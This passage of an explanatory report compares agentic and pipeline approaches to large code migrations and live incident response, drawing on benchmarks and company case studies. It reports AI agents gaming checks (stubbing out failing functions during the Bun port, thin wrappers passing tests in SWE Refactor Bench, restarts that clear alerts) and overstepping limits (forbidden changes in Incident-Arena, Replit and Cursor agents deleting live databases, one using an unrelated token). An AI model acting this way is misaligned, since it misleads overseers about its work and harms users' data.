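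Asana and OpenAI published these accounts as partners, and their comparison with five years and $6 million of manual work overstates the agents' advantage. Gergely learned from Asana that the manual work would have been spread over five years as a low priority, rather than done continuously. The $6 million came from multiplying a generous time estimate per file by more than 3,000 files, and he thinks it is probably too high. He still finds the two weeks credible.

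Airbnb's result shows that this kind of migration doesn't need an agent if a company is willing to tune the pipeline and finish 3 per cent of the files by hand. Asana's agents spared its engineers most of the work of building and tuning a pipeline. But Asana also had much better models, which might have made Airbnb's pipeline quicker to build too.

### Pipelines across many repositories in 2026

The financial-data company Bloomberg had to migrate thousands of repositories, each with its own owners. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on two campaigns. One replaced the files that specify how to build C++ programs, and the other changed how Python programs package the outside libraries they depend on. In both, fixed code sorts the repositories into groups, gathers information and writes the prompt.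 The scaffold then checks the model's result and allows up to three retries. Finally, it opens a pull request, a proposed change for the owners to review and merge.

In the C++ campaign, the model extracted the source files, libraries and settings from each old build file into a fixed format, and templates produced the new file from that. A mistake in a template therefore needed correcting only once, rather than in each repository. Another 1,877 projects were so uniform that an ordinary converter could handle them without a model. The Python programs varied much more, so the model wrote those changes itself.

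These systems are partly agentic because the model works in a short agent loop within its own stage, averaging about 13 turns in the C++ campaign and 63 in the Python one. But people wrote all the steps before and after that stage in advance. The team first had a model sort the repositories, but stopped because it could put the same package in different groups on different runs. As models improved, the team let them do more of the writing but did not let them do any of the checking.

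The outcomes at least two months after each pull request were as follows:

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

More of the changes were usable than were merged. Neither migration was urgent, and most owners hadn't decided whether to merge. In 34 of 51 repositories that rejected a Python change, the owners later did the migration themselves, and 14 of those 34 reused most of the generated code. Corchero and colleagues estimate that the merged changes replaced well over a thousand person-days of manual work. That figure relies on their guess that each repository would have taken one or two days to migrate by hand, and it doesn't subtract the time spent building the pipelines or reviewing the results.

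Spotify replaced the script that edits the code with an agent, but fixed code still selects the repositories and opens the pull requests. By November 2025, Spotify's teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's changes, and the company reported that migrations took 60 to 90 per cent less time. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that the rate later reached 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days.

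### An agent that writes the rules

An agent can also help write a rule-based program, which people then run without the agent. *What we learned using AI agents to refactor a monolith* (Wang, Duso and Valencik, 2026) describes this approach at 1Password, which makes a password manager and wanted to split a program of several million lines into separate services. Agents helped write parts of an analyser that traces how the pieces of the program depend on one another. The analyser's results, combined with information about database queries and live traffic, gave the company a map of which code belongs to which part of the business and an order for separating those parts.

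The agents could choose their steps while writing the analyser, but no model makes choices when the analyser runs. It produces the same map from the same code every time, and engineers can check that map instead of debating a model's description of the program.

1Password used the same kind of analysis for a long-postponed clean-up. Its code started database transactions with a function that crashed when the database didn't respond, and the team wanted it to return an error instead. An analysis program listed more than 3,000 calls to this function. The team sorted them into a few patterns and wrote a template for each. Agents then made the edits in parallel, in separate copies of the code, with instructions to stop and ask about anything that didn't fit. The editing took a few hours, far less than the preparation. Given the list and templates, a pipeline with one model call for each place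 on the list could plausibly have made the edits too.

### When a pipeline is enough

These cases suggest that a fixed pipeline is enough for a large refactoring when people can list the places to change, the edits are nearly independent, and each edit is easy to check.

The list is incomplete when a program uses reflection or connects its parts only while running. Google's index missed some connections made by Guice, a library that connects parts this way. Bloomberg's pipeline filled one such gap by using logs from live systems to find Python modules that programs load as plug-ins, which a search of the source code doesn't reveal. For other refactorings, making the list is most of the work. If the online shop wants to separate billing from the rest of its code, someone first has to decide which code counts as billing.

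Edits depend on each other when they change what one part of a program passes to another. Google had this problem when it replaced Joda-Time, an old library for dates and times. If a function starts returning a new type of time interval, every caller may have to change too. The pipeline therefore groups connected files and gives each group to the model in one prompt. At the edges of a group, it can add functions that convert between the old and new types, so that code outside the group can be changed later. Engineers estimated that the pipeline saved about 89 per cent of the time on small groups, but people still had to plan the order of changes and coordinate the reviewers for the largest ones.

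Small error rates also compound in large groups, such as the 200 callers of `format_price`. A model that independently gets each file right 97 per cent of the time would get all fifty files in a group right on the first attempt only 22 per cent of the time.

Order matters even more when a change affects stored data. When 1Password's agents tried to extract a service from the main program, they planned to fill in identifiers for existing database rows before updating the code that adds new rows. Rows added between the two steps could have lacked an identifier. Such mistakes continued even after the team gave explicit instructions about the order. Wang and colleagues estimated a productivity gain of only 20 to 30 per cent for this work, so it was difficult for agents too.

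Bloomberg's two campaigns show the value of an easy check. A new C++ build file is probably right if the program compiles and passes its tests, and the pipeline can run both checks before anyone reviews the change. A Python program, however, can start normally with a library missing and fail only when someone uses the feature that needs it. Corchero and colleagues think this difference is a large part of why owners merged C++ changes more than three times as often as Python changes, although the C++ projects were also more alike and had an engineer to help with reviews.

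Even when all these conditions hold, a pipeline is only worth building if there are enough similar changes. Bloomberg's team didn't write special rules for groups of about twenty repositories or fewer. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) found a similar gap when Google moved its software to a different kind of processor. Of 38,156 recorded changes, only 74 rewrote instructions specific to the old processor, and Google's system for large-scale changes had produced 1 per cent of those. With so few cases, a special program might not have been worth writing. An agent has a clear advantage here, because Asana's five-sentence prompt would have taken no longer to write for twenty files than for three thousand.

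## Whole-repository migration by agents

Agents working alone fail at most jobs that move a whole program to another language or framework, even though this is where fixed pipelines should be weakest and agents most needed. There is no long list of similar edits to work through, and a choice made in one file, such as which function releases a piece of memory, can affect hundreds of others. One engineer used agents to rewrite half a million lines of code, but he chose the order of the stages himself.

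### Twenty migrations with hidden checks

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 migrations of real open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. In seven tasks, the agent changes the programming language, for example from C to Rust. In another seven, it replaces the framework, the library around which an application is organised. In three, it moves a program to a different platform, such as another kind of processor, and in the last three it replaces the build system, which turns source code into a finished product. The projects range from about 800 to 358,000 lines of code. The agent gets 6 to 30 hours, the original program and the software tools for both the old and the new version, but no internet access.

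A finished migration has to meet two conditions. The old technology must be gone from the repository and from everything the build uses, and the program's behaviour must stay the same. Hong and colleagues write the condition on behaviour as

```
O(R_S) = O(R_A)
```

where R_A is the original repository, R_S is the one the agent submits, and O(R) is everything an outsider can observe about the program that R builds, such as its output or the files it installs.

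Ordinary tests check only behaviour and therefore can't show whether a migration has happened. When an agent fixes a bug, at least one test fails beforehand, so a pass is a sign of progress. In a migration, the original program already passes every test, and an agent that returns the repository unchanged gets a perfect score. Adding more of these tests doesn't help, because the original passes those too. Training a model on these tests alone would reward it for doing nothing.

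Hong and colleagues therefore begin with an audit. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers questions written for that project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. A submission that fails any question scores zero.

The migrated programs must next pass fixed checks, which total 130,118 across the 20 tasks. Hong and colleagues ran the original programs and recorded the results, which the migrated versions must reproduce. The agent never sees these checks, and failing even one also results in a score of zero.

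Finally, six other agents receive both versions and have an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Their opinions don't count. To reject a submission, an agent has to write a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the migrated version. If *s* of the six find nothing, the score out of 100 is

```
100 × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)
```

A submission that withstands four of the six verifying agents scores 80, but Hong and colleagues count a submission as accepted only if it withstands all six.

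### Where the 520 runs failed

Eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, made 520 attempts. Of these, 340 passed the audit and 88 also passed every fixed check. The verifying agents accepted 28 of those 88. The overall acceptance rate was 5.4 per cent, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution. Claude Opus 5 did best, with a score of 47.0 and five accepted migrations out of 20, at an average cost of $75 per task. The same model in the same agent, Claude Code, had solved 99.4 per cent of the corrected SWE-Bench Pro problems.

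| Type of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

Language rewrites score lowest, as expected if redesigning the code is the hard part. But each type has only three to seven tasks, so one easy task can change how the types compare. All six accepted build migrations came from one project, and nine of the 14 accepted framework migrations came from the smallest program in the benchmark.

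Most of the failed migrations changed the program's behaviour, often only slightly. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of the fixed checks, but only 26 per cent passed them all. Eighteen runs failed exactly one check. In four of these, different models moved a website from the Vue framework to React and failed the same check out of 21,769. The original home page sends visitors to an address ending in `/#/`, but the new versions left out the `#`, which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links.

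The verifying agents found subtler differences, in a median of 17 minutes. For example, one library for reading data files accepted times with a decimal comma, such as `21:59:43,10`, but the version rewritten in Zig treated them as ordinary text. The two verifying agents that used Claude Opus 5 each found a fault in more than half of the 88 submissions, and the other four each found one in about a quarter. Without the two Opus 5 agents, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. Acceptance depends on which agents do the verifying, and stronger ones may later reject some of the accepted migrations.

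This is a strict standard for practical work. Airbnb's engineers finished their last hundred or so test files by hand, and a team could also finish a migration that fails a dozen checks by hand. The results show that agents rarely complete such a migration without help, but an incomplete one may still save a lot of work.

### Thirty runs that kept the old behaviour

Thirty runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit, and Hong and colleagues describe them as having skipped the migration. In their examples, an agent can copy the C code into a new file and change only the file's name, write a thin layer of Rust that passes every request to the old C code, or rewrite some functions and leave the others calling the old implementation. Tests of behaviour can't detect any of these shortcuts.

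The description fits some of the 30 runs better than others. In five runs, the task was to move cmark, a program that converts formatted text, from C to Rust. Each agent wrote the whole program in Rust and met seven of the audit's eight criteria. It failed the remaining one because it had translated the C statement by statement without redesigning the program. The Rust still managed memory by hand, so it gained little of the safety that is the main reason for moving to Rust.

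The audit seems mostly reliable. Two researchers from outside the project judged 156 submissions using the same criteria and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter. But Hong and colleagues graded only the final code, so the count doesn't show whether an agent avoided the work deliberately, ran out of time or misunderstood what it had to replace.

Hong and colleagues tested only agents, Claude Code and Codex, and no single model calls or fixed pipelines. Their benchmark therefore measures how well agents migrate repositories but doesn't show that agents are needed. An agent would also have to succeed often enough for the team using it, and the best configuration completed only a quarter of the migrations. If a team needs half of them to succeed, nobody has yet shown that any system, agentic or not, can do the job.

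### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Until 2026 it was written mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust.

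In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he completed the rewrite in 11 days in May, using about 50 workflows in Claude Code and up to 64 copies of Claude at once. His account is detailed, but he has an interest in the outcome, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and much of the rewrite used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner made the two largest decisions himself. He would port everything at once, so that nobody had to write temporary code to connect the two languages, and the Rust would follow the Zig so closely that it looked like a mechanical translation. The work then went through these stages:

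```
write a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust
work out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory
translate 1,448 files, after a trial on 3
fix about 16,000 compiler errors, package by package
get Bun's commands to run, one by one
fix failing tests, first on one machine and then on six platforms
```

In the main stages, a workflow went through a list of files, errors or failing tests. For each item or group of items, one copy of Claude wrote the change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that freed memory that another library was still using, although the code had compiled without errors.

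The order within each workflow was therefore fixed before it ran, but Sumner revised the overall plan as he went. For most of the 11 days he read the output, looked for problems and had Claude edit the workflows. Two minutes into the full translation, the copies of Claude began undoing one another's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. Rust packages can't depend on one another in a circle, but his preparations had left many that did, so he added a workflow to decide where the code should go and another to move it. Later, when told to make the packages compile, Claude replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed long comments excusing such workarounds and told the reviewers to reject them.

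In this report's terms, Sumner ran fixed pipelines with agents inside them and chose the next pipeline himself. The agents had less freedom than usual and mainly chose what to read and how to edit it. They couldn't run the compiler while translating files. To repair compiler errors, the workflow ran the compiler at the start and saved the errors for the agents. It later handled crashes and failing tests in much the same way. A single call with the right files might have been enough for much of the translation, but Sumner had no reason to test that.

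Checks by the compiler, the reviewing agents and Bun's existing tests guided the work. The tests, which make about a million comparisons, are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows was the last platform to pass.

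The port has also had some real use. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Anthropic had therefore already shipped the Rust version to users, although Bun's site offered it only as a test release. This use shows that the program works, but not how many differences six verifying agents would find.

Bun's Rust code might not pass an audit like the one for cmark either, because Sumner asked for a close translation, which that audit penalised. After the release, he plans to reduce the amount of "unsafe" code, in which Rust relaxes its memory checks. Translating closely first was sensible for Bun, because engineers could compare each new file with its original and leave the redesign until they had a working program.

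### Fixed code in charge of several agents

*CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives much of Sumner's supervising role to an ordinary program. Agents in eight roles do the work, and written rules determine which role comes next. One agent studies the old program and designs the new one. Another divides the job into milestones, each with tests to pass. A planner then writes an outline of the new program, with names and empty functions for the other agents to fill in.

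For each milestone, a translating agent writes the code. A separate agent runs the tests for that milestone and all earlier ones, and reports any failures for the translator to repair. In the experiments, the translator had up to six attempts at each milestone. After the last milestone, another agent compares the old and new programs part by part, and anything missing becomes a new milestone. The rules for ending the job depend on the recorded results, so an agent can't end it by announcing that it has finished.

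Habibi and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones on nine programs, using Claude Sonnet 5 throughout. Unlike Hong and colleagues, they included a fixed pipeline, which translated each module in a separate call and then made up to three rounds of repairs based on the test failures. The single agent was GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. The table gives the number of tests passed for two Java libraries translated into Python and for a Python program, which manages optical connections in network switches, translated into Rust.

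| System | Command-line library (381 tests) | Validation library (462 tests) | Switch program (105 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 370 | 403 | nothing testable |
| Single agent | 368 | 381 | 27 |
| CodeMeepo | 380 | 452 | 105 |

On the two libraries, the fixed pipeline did slightly better than the single agent, so letting the model choose its steps isn't always better, even for translating a whole repository. The switch program was much harder because it runs several tasks at once, uses three databases and has to stay compatible with the other software it relies on. The pipeline produced nothing that the tests could run.

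The result for the switch program is only weak evidence that the job needs an agent, because a better pipeline might have done more. This one translated each module without the output of the other calls, and on the command-line library a single naming mismatch caused 243 of the 271 failures before repair. A designer could give every call a shared list of names, much as CodeMeepo's planner does, and allow more than three rounds of repair.

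The strongest rival was ReCodeAgent, another multi-agent system, which passed 53 of the 105 tests on the switch program. CodeMeepo passed all 105, but the comparison favours it. Habibi and colleagues wrote the tests, and CodeMeepo had to keep working until they passed before it could count a milestone as finished, which explains part of its perfect score. ReCodeAgent could run the same tests, but it relied mainly on tests that it translated or wrote itself. Habibi and colleagues also built the version of ReCodeAgent that they tested.

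That rule is still useful. The single agent could run the compiler and the tests, but on three of the nine programs it stopped with code that didn't compile or that the tests couldn't load. In CodeMeepo, ordinary code checked the results and sent the work back. The part-by-part comparison also found four behaviours of the switch program that none of the 105 tests covered, including its command-line options, and CodeMeepo added a milestone for each.

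### Searching the code or delegating the work

In CodeMeepo, people decided in advance how the agents would share the work. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested letting the agent decide for itself, using 100 refactoring tasks in Python repositories. Each task required changes to between 2 and 31 files, and most of the comparisons used Qwen3.6 Flash, an inexpensive model.

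An agent with ordinary commands for searching and editing completed 73 per cent of the tasks. When it could also search an index of the repository by meaning, it completed 86 per cent. When it could instead hand parts of the work to sub-agents, it completed 66 per cent. With the index, it completed every task it had completed with sub-agents, plus twenty more. Even on the 81 tasks where the agent used its sub-agents, it completed only 70.4 per cent.

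The index helped because Ben Amor and colleagues split files at the boundaries of functions and classes, so each search result was a complete unit. When they cut the files into fixed-length pieces instead, the success rate fell to 57 per cent, lower than with no index. With the better index, three other models improved by 6 to 12 percentage points.

Clear instructions mattered at least as much. The agent with the better index completed 86 per cent of the tasks when the request explained what to change, where and how. It completed 74 per cent when the request left out how, and 56 per cent when the request only vaguely named the kind of change.

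Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be chance. The tests checked the structure of the edited code without running the program. All the systems were agents, so this experiment also can't show whether a pipeline would have been enough. But it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the code to change and knowing how to change it. Google's migration pipeline found that code through an index of references and got its instructions from engineers, which may be why it didn't need an agent.

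### What agents refactor in practice

Most refactoring by agents is much smaller in scale than rewriting Bun. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects. In 26.1 per cent of the commits, the agent's commit message stated an intention to refactor and the code contained at least one refactoring. These commits contained 32,611 refactorings.

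Horikawa and colleagues classify 52.4 per cent of these refactorings as "high-level", meaning that they change the part of a class, method or field that other code can see but leave the code inside the same. Such a change need not be a redesign, since the term includes renaming a method or moving a class to another folder. Another 27.6 per cent were changes within a method, such as renaming a variable, which was the most common refactoring of all. The remaining 20.0 per cent changed both the visible part and the code inside. The proportions for human programmers are similar, at 54.9, 24.4 and 20.7 per cent.

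Agents and human developers differ more in their stated reasons for refactoring. Only 1.1 per cent of the agents' refactoring commits were meant to remove duplicated code and 4.6 per cent to make code reusable, compared with 13.7 and 12.9 per cent in an earlier study of human developers. The typical commit didn't change the number of known design flaws, but there were exceptions. For example, when agents moved part of a class into a new subclass, the original class shrank by a median of 87.5 lines.

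The agents mostly made small edits, many of them renames, which a language server can carry out without a model once someone has chosen the new name. The commits are poor evidence about what the agents of 2026 could do, because 89 per cent come from OpenAI's Codex and they date from the early period of such agents. They also don't show who chose the work. If programmers mainly asked for tidying, the agents had little opportunity to redesign anything.

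### Which part of a migration needs model-chosen steps

The case for needing an agent is strongest for redesigning code across many files, much weaker for planning the order of the work, and somewhere in between for fixing the last failures.

Sumner set the order of the stages in the Bun port and changed it when something went wrong, so no model had to keep deciding what came next. In CodeMeepo, a model lists the milestones at the start, ordinary code works through them, and the model adds to the list only if the comparison finds something missing. Both approaches need a person or a model to revise the plan. Sumner spent most of 11 days watching the work, and a team that can't spare an engineer like him may have to leave more of the planning to a model.

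Redesign is harder to plan in advance because a decision in one file can cause errors in others, and those errors may show that the decision was wrong. One of the C programs that Habibi and colleagues tested let several parts of the code change the same memory, which Rust forbids, so the program needed a different structure. The fixed pipeline and the single agent both failed to produce a version that compiled. CodeMeepo and ReCodeAgent both succeeded, using agents that could investigate and revise within stages set by people. The low scores for language rewrites in *SWE Refactor Bench* also suggest that redesign is difficult, though the agents tested there had no stages set for them. Sumner avoided much of the problem by working out the memory rules beforehand and postponing the rest of the redesign. A team that accepts a close translation may therefore need less from an agent than one that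 wants the program to look as if it had been written in Rust from the start.

When a test can reveal a failure, an ordinary program can run the test, pass the failure to a model and check the repair. The agents that Hong and colleagues tested weren't told which of the preset checks they had failed, so their near misses don't show that they couldn't fix the faults. In one task, five models produced a software package that worked but had a blank description page. A single model call could probably have fixed that if the scaffold had reported it. Other failures, such as a crash that occurs only when two tasks run at once, may need an agent to investigate, because each experiment depends on what the last one revealed.

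There is no list to work through for the differences that existing tests miss. A program can feed random inputs to the old and new versions and compare the results, as programmers have long done to test compilers. But it will rarely produce an input such as a time with a decimal comma unless its designer thought to vary the punctuation. The verifying agents could read both versions of the code, suspect a difference and write a test for it. They found at least one difference in 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed every fixed check, which is a good reason to use agents to test a migration even when a pipeline has written it.

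## Diagnosing and operating live systems

During an outage, engineers have only the live system to examine, while a team migrating a program can run the old version as often as it likes. Customers are using the live system, and a restart may erase the evidence. Agents should be especially useful in an outage because each query depends on the last answer and every minute costs sales. Most of the time they save comes from reading the system's state without waiting for an engineer. If they can also make repairs, they often save only a little more time, but they could then damage live data.

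### What a copy of the system leaves out

Some faults depend on conditions that a sandbox doesn't have. For example, a badly written database query can finish instantly on a test table of a thousand orders but might take 40 seconds on an online shop's 50 million real orders. Copying all the live data into the sandbox would expose customers' addresses, and the sandbox would still lack the other queries competing for the same disk.

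Intermittent faults are even harder to reproduce. Suppose the shop charges one customer in 2,000 twice. An engineer would have to place about 6,000 test orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it happens only when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, test orders placed one at a time will never trigger it.

A system can also stay broken after the cause has gone. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated failures, describes a hotel-booking program whose parts wait 50 milliseconds for a connection and retry up to 30 times. The program handles 3,000 requests per second until a brief burst of other work slows the processor. Every request then times out and retries immediately, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. A fresh copy with the same code and settings would run normally without that load.

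In a staged release, a company tests a new version on the live system by giving it to perhaps 1 per cent of customers, comparing their error rate with everyone else's, and then extending or withdrawing the release. A short script can carry out this procedure even though it is adaptive, but finding out why the new version fails may take an investigation.

In a sandbox, each repair can start from a fresh copy of the system, but repairs to a live system can't. An engineer can reverse a setting but can't recall a refund that has reached a customer's bank. The earlier bound on replacing a sequence of tests with a fixed batch therefore doesn't apply to repairs. It does apply to queries that only read data, because they rarely interfere with one another.

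### One outage, step by step

At eight on a Friday evening, a fifth of an online shop's payments start to fail. The error rates show that the payment service is timing out, and its logs show that it can't connect to the database. The database allows 200 connections, and all of them are in use. The connection list shows that the order-history page holds 150 of them, nearly all running the same slow query. The release log shows that a new version of that page went live at 7.40.

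The first repair restores the old version, but payments keep failing because the slow queries that had already started still occupy their connections. A second change ends those queries, and a few checks show payments are going through. Nobody would have looked at the order-history page first, so it matters to choose each diagnostic query based on the previous result.

In the tool-like version, the model proposes each command, and an engineer reads it, runs it and returns the result. In the agentic version, the model runs the commands itself and makes both repairs without approval.

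Clark and colleagues found that agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before making their first change. Suppose this outage takes 24 such commands, two changes and four final checks. The model takes 10 seconds to choose each step, the command takes 5 seconds to run, and a step the engineer has to handle takes 45 seconds more. The table also includes an agent that can read freely but leaves changes to the engineer.

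| Arrangement | Exchanges with the engineer | Time if the engineer is at the desk | Time if the engineer arrives after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like system | 30 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Agent that only reads | 2 | 9 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Agent that reads and repairs | 0 | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

When the engineer is at the desk, the read-only agent shortens the outage by 21 minutes compared with the tool-like system, and the repairing agent shortens it by 22.5. The read-only agent still saves 21 minutes if the engineer spends five minutes considering each change, since the outage then lasts 17.5 minutes instead of 38.5. Authority to make changes matters much more if nobody is available for an hour.

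A fixed pipeline can also shorten the outage. If 12 of the 24 queries are the same in every outage, a script can run them together and give the model all the results. The tool-like version then takes 19 exchanges and 19 minutes.

These times apply only if the investigation goes well. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents took an average of 6 to 22 minutes to repair a fault, depending on the agent and model. Runs that reached the time limit were counted as 30 minutes.

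### Permission to read and permission to change

Diagnosis mostly requires read access, and companies report that agents make it faster. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that one system, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3 per cent over six months. Another, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8 per cent. Both figures come from the companies that built the systems, and nobody has independently replicated them.

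Reading carries some risk too. A large query can slow a database that is already overloaded, and logs may contain customers' details. An agent may also find a password that lets it do far more than read. The company therefore has to enforce the read-only limit through the agent's access rights and keep other passwords out of the files it can open.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a compromise in which one agent diagnoses the fault with read-only access and another suggests a repair. The second agent can use only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service. Fixed code checks each suggestion and returns the reason if it breaks a rule, and the agent gets up to three attempts. Even with these limits, the agent could still restart the wrong service.

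### What the benchmarks of incident response measure

Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping online services running. Most benchmarks for it use Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and connects the parts of a large service. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents resolved only 11.4 per cent of its reliability problems. AIOpsLab, another early benchmark, tests diagnosis more than repair. In the version that *AOI* (2026) used, 13 of the 86 problems required a repair.

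An agent could pass these early tests without repairing anything. Clark and colleagues note that a script can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the system. This clears the alert, which is what the benchmark checks, but doesn't fix the defect.

*ITBench-AA* (2026), a successor by Artificial Analysis and IBM, tests only diagnosis. It uses recordings of 59 incidents, so an agent can't run new experiments. According to TokenFeed, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score when the benchmark launched in May, at 47 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 46 per cent with an average of 31 turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, so longer investigations weren't necessarily better.

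*SREGym* tests agents on 90 problems in running systems. Agents repaired 40 to 79 per cent of the faults, and both diagnosed and repaired 27 to 61 per cent, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were unrelated disturbances. The disturbances made diagnosis worse for every agent, because agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. When a disk returned occasional errors, Claude Code and an operations agent called Stratus blamed the application every time and never examined the disk.

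Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it 22 to 62 per cent of the time. Some kept trying until something worked. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the way it reverses a failed repair before trying another. Other agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, which an engineer's written instructions would also prescribe.

### Agents against a fixed runbook

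Engineers on call often follow a runbook, a set of instructions for responding to each kind of alert. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turned one into a script and compared it with agents on three running applications. The script, which doesn't use a model, restores the previous version when errors rise or responses slow down, adds copies of a service that is unavailable or overloaded, and restarts most other failing parts.

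About sixty faults appeared over an hour, often several at once. Every two minutes, each system had up to 110 seconds to respond. The score was

```
100 × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3
```

where *a* is 1 if the system linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it named the exact cause, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Otherwise they are 0. An attempt at a forbidden operation would have halved the score, but no system made one.

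| System | How it chooses its steps | With Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook (no model) | Fixed rules | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules and one model call per turn | 41.3 | 31.3 |
| RAG | Prepared searches and one model call per turn | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| ReAct | Agent loop | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Claude Code | Agent loop | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Codex | Agent loop | 8.1 | 20.4 |

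Despite its name, Keep-agent is a fixed pipeline with authority to act. Rules group the alerts, then one model call returns a diagnosis and a repair, which ordinary code carries out. RAG uses the same model call but leaves the grouping to the model. Keep-agent scored much higher, so ordinary code grouped the alerts better than either model did.

No agent loop scored higher than the runbook, but none of the systems was good at repair. The runbook repaired 2.4 per cent of faults in time, and none repaired more. Even so, customers had 11 per cent more failed or slow requests with the runbook than when nobody intervened.

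Agent loops were also at a disadvantage because most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes and an agent needs time to run its queries. In easier runs with five faults that lasted until the end, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of them. Tian and colleagues chose cheap models, so the result doesn't show that a runbook would beat the best agents of late 2026.

### Repairs that don't last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested newer models, but only as agents. It created 20 outages in three business applications, including an online shop, and gave each agent an hour. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic, make a repair that survived a restart or a recurrence of the fault's trigger, and leave protected data and settings alone.

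The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, averaged over all levels of reasoning effort.

Agents usually found a correct first action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. Of the 1,638 runs in which an agent made every change in the reference solution, only 59 per cent passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests remained. Most of the other failed runs did not pass a safety check, often because the agent had altered a setting that was already right. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest more than doubled the cost but improved the pass rate by less than five percentage points.

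Improving the scaffold, the fixed code around the agent, might prevent some of these failures. The scaffold could monitor the error rate for ten minutes after a repair and call the model again if the service hadn't recovered. It could also revoke the agent's permission to make changes once the service was healthy.

Across the 3,000 runs, agents made 448 forbidden changes that led to failure, or about one for every seven runs. GPT-6 Astra made them in only roughly 4 per cent of its runs. If the shop counts such a change as harm and tolerates it in only 1 per cent of outages, these tests don't show that any agent is safe enough to repair the shop's outages. By the earlier definition, then, they don't show that the work needs an agent.

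Other studies that Fu and colleagues cite also find a large gap between diagnosis and repair. In one, models chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5 to 62 per cent of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. On a benchmark of faulty and slow databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of cases, and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that agents should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority show that the service recovers and the side effects are acceptable. Current results give much stronger support for letting agents investigate than for letting them choose repairs freely.

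### Coding agents that deleted live data

The best-known losses of live data happened during ordinary development work. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

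The agent could change the live database even though it was only developing the program. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable". Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad also said that users could restore a backup with one click, and that Replit was building a mode that would let them plan with the agent without risking their code.

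In late April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the agent had run into a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

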